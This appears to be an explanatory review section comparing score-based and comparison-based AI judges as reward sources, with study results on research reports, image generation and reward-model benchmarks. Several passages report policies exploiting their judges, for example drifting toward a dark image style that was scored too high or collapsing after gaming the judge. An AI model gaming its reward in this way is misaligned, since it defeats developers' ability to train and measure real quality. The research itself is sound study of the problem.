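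Judges of both kinds can also prefer an answer because it is long or because they wrote it. Reflection AI's judge preferred longer answers, so the developers subtracted a penalty that grew with length.

Judges that compare answers seem easier to distract than judges that score them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that a judge likes but that don't make an answer better. This reversed about 35 percent of comparisons but only 9 percent of judgements based on scores. A slight push can reverse a comparison between two similar answers, while a coarse scale may give both answers the same scores as before. Scores may therefore be more robust partly because the scale is coarse, which also hides real differences between answers.

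Policies can find such features on their own during training, so a judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers may still give a worse reward.

### Policies trained on scores and on win rates

Yang and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of the two formats in training. They kept the policy, the prompts and the judge the same, and changed only how the judge's verdicts became rewards. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the judge a 72-billion-parameter one. In the tournaments, the judge picked winners from small groups of reports, and each report earned a point for every round it won. The table shows scores on a benchmark of research reports:

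| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores for each criterion, added up | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores for each criterion, normalised separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best of ten settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The untrained model scored 32.1, so the policy trained on one overall score first improved and then lost all its gains. Comparing all pairs did better than every scoring method after one pass. After two passes, scoring separate criteria did just as well, if the program normalised the scores for each criterion before adding them up. Without that step, criteria on which the reports differ widely can outweigh the others.

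Yang and colleagues overstate the advantage of tournaments by emphasising the best of ten settings. Each setting had a single run, and the results varied without a clear pattern. With tournaments between two reports at a time, three repeats gave 52.3 after one pass and four gave 46.3. On average, tournaments were only about a point better than comparing all pairs, though most needed fewer calls. The same model supplied the rewards and graded the final reports in these tests, which could favour policies that had learned its preferences. Yang and colleagues report that tournaments remained effective with other judges.

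*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a test that separates the effect of the format from that of the judge even more cleanly. When an image generator was trained on a reward model's scores, its images drifted towards a dark style that the reward model scored highly. The developers then compared the same scores within each group of images and trained the generator only on the resulting win rates. This greatly reduced the drift, even though the reward model was unchanged and still scored each image separately.

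A likely reason is that win rates limit the influence of an extreme score. If one of eight images scores far above seven similar ones, its advantage is about 2.6 with scores but 1.5 with win rates. This helps if the reward model scored the image too high, but it slows learning if the image is much better than the others.

### Graded comparisons with a reference

Reflection AI's method combines features of both formats. Its judge compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and picks one of five grades, from strongly worse to strongly better. The program converts the grades to rewards between 0 and 1. Like scoring, this method takes one call per answer, and the grade also records roughly how strong the preference is.

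The developers tried two alternatives. Plain scores for the answers in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Rewards based on the judge's confidence in its choice instead exaggerated differences, and were often close to the maximum even when the two answers were equally good. The report doesn't include results for policies trained on plain scores. Dividing by the standard deviation would stretch a narrow range, so the narrowness matters mainly if it creates ties or makes the differences between answers small relative to the judge's errors.

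A reference answer has to be about as good as the policy's answers. If it is too weak, every new answer is judged strongly better and gets a reward of 1, just as every answer gets a 5 on a scale that is too easy. Reflection AI found that some reference answers were too easy to beat from the start, and that those from mid-sized models became too easy to beat by the end of training.

Comparisons didn't prevent the policy from exploiting the judge either. In the first version of the training recipe, this exploitation caused the policy to collapse after it had improved. The final version used a stronger judge, better reference answers, and penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for withholding an answer. Human raters preferred the finished model to GLM-5.2, another open model, 56.3 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate the developers had predicted from automated comparisons.

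### One judge, both formats

A judge can learn to score answers from comparisons, even if nobody has scored any answers. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge in four steps.

1. The judge reads one answer, writes criteria for it and gives it a score. It does this several times for the preferred answer and several times for the rejected one.
2. The program calculates the average score of each answer.
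3. An assessment of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average. An assessment of the rejected answer earns a reward if its score is below the preferred answer's average.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded assessments more likely.

Suppose the rejected answer's scores average 5, and the judge scores the preferred answer 8, 7 and 4 in three assessments. The assessment that gave 8 earns 1.4 because its score is more than 2 points above that average. The one that gave 7 earns 1.2, and the one that gave 4 earns nothing. *IRPM* (2026) also trains a scoring judge on comparisons by sampling groups of assessments for the preferred and rejected answers.

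Jian and colleagues then asked the same trained judge to compare two answers directly, without further training. They tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers to make judging harder. Each figure is the average of four runs:

| Test | 8B, scoring | 8B, comparing | 14B, scoring | 14B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
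| RM-Bench | 78.7 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 66.4 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 70.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 76.7 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 90.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 88.1 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 |

Seeing both answers helped the judge most on chat, where a good answer is hard to define in advance. It helped little on mathematics, where the judge can check each answer separately, and it made the judge slightly worse on safety. A safety judgement often depends on a fixed rule, such as refusing dangerous requests, and a second answer may only distract the judge from it.

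An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on the same comparisons, scored 89.9 on RewardBench. It did as well as the comparing judge, although it reads only one answer at a time. On RM-Bench it scored only 70.9, well below the judge in either format. So when style makes answers harder to judge, the written assessment seems to matter more than whether answers are scored one at a time or compared.

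Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on RewardBench in 2024. Their judges that compared answers scored at most 90.0, lower than any of their reward models that score one answer at a time. The best of these judges was trained on the annotators' choices without their explanations. The others also learned to imitate the annotators' short explanations, whereas Jian and colleagues reinforced whatever assessments led to the right verdict.

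Jian and colleagues also used their scoring judge to train policies. Training with it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test from 40.1 to 49.2. Training with Skywork, an existing reward model trained on comparisons, raised it to 46.7. But Skywork was built on a different model and trained on different data, and nobody trained a policy on the new judge's comparisons. The experiment therefore supports using scoring judges as a source of rewards, but it doesn't show that comparisons would have done worse.

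### Why the results differ

Preference strength explains most of the gap that Wang and colleagues found between scores and plain comparisons. It doesn't explain the translation results, because in the simulated version of that experiment, the program turned the difference between two overlap scores into a probability. The comparisons therefore recorded strength, and scores still did better. It also doesn't explain the results for research reports, where win rates discard strength but still beat a single overall score.

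Data quality can change the results as much as the format does. Cleaning the chatbot comparisons added 1.4 points on RewardBench, while keeping only the most consistent translation raters made little difference to the reward models. Random label errors may do less harm than expected. When Jian and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels for a standard comparing judge, its best accuracy stayed at 87.2 percent. When they reversed half, which removes all information from the labels, accuracy fell to chance.

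The task seems to explain more of the pattern. Comparisons did best when the reward had to distinguish similar answers to the same prompt without a fixed standard, as with chat and research reports. Scores did best when the test ranked outputs across prompts, as with the translations, or when each answer could be checked against a rule, as with safety. Scores were also harder to manipulate. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in their models, judges and training methods.

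A more decisive test would have one group of people score answers one at a time, have a similar group compare the same answers, and train the same modern language model on each set of judgements. None of these studies did that. The translation study came closest, but its models are long out of date, and the annotators judging chatbot answers always saw both answers.
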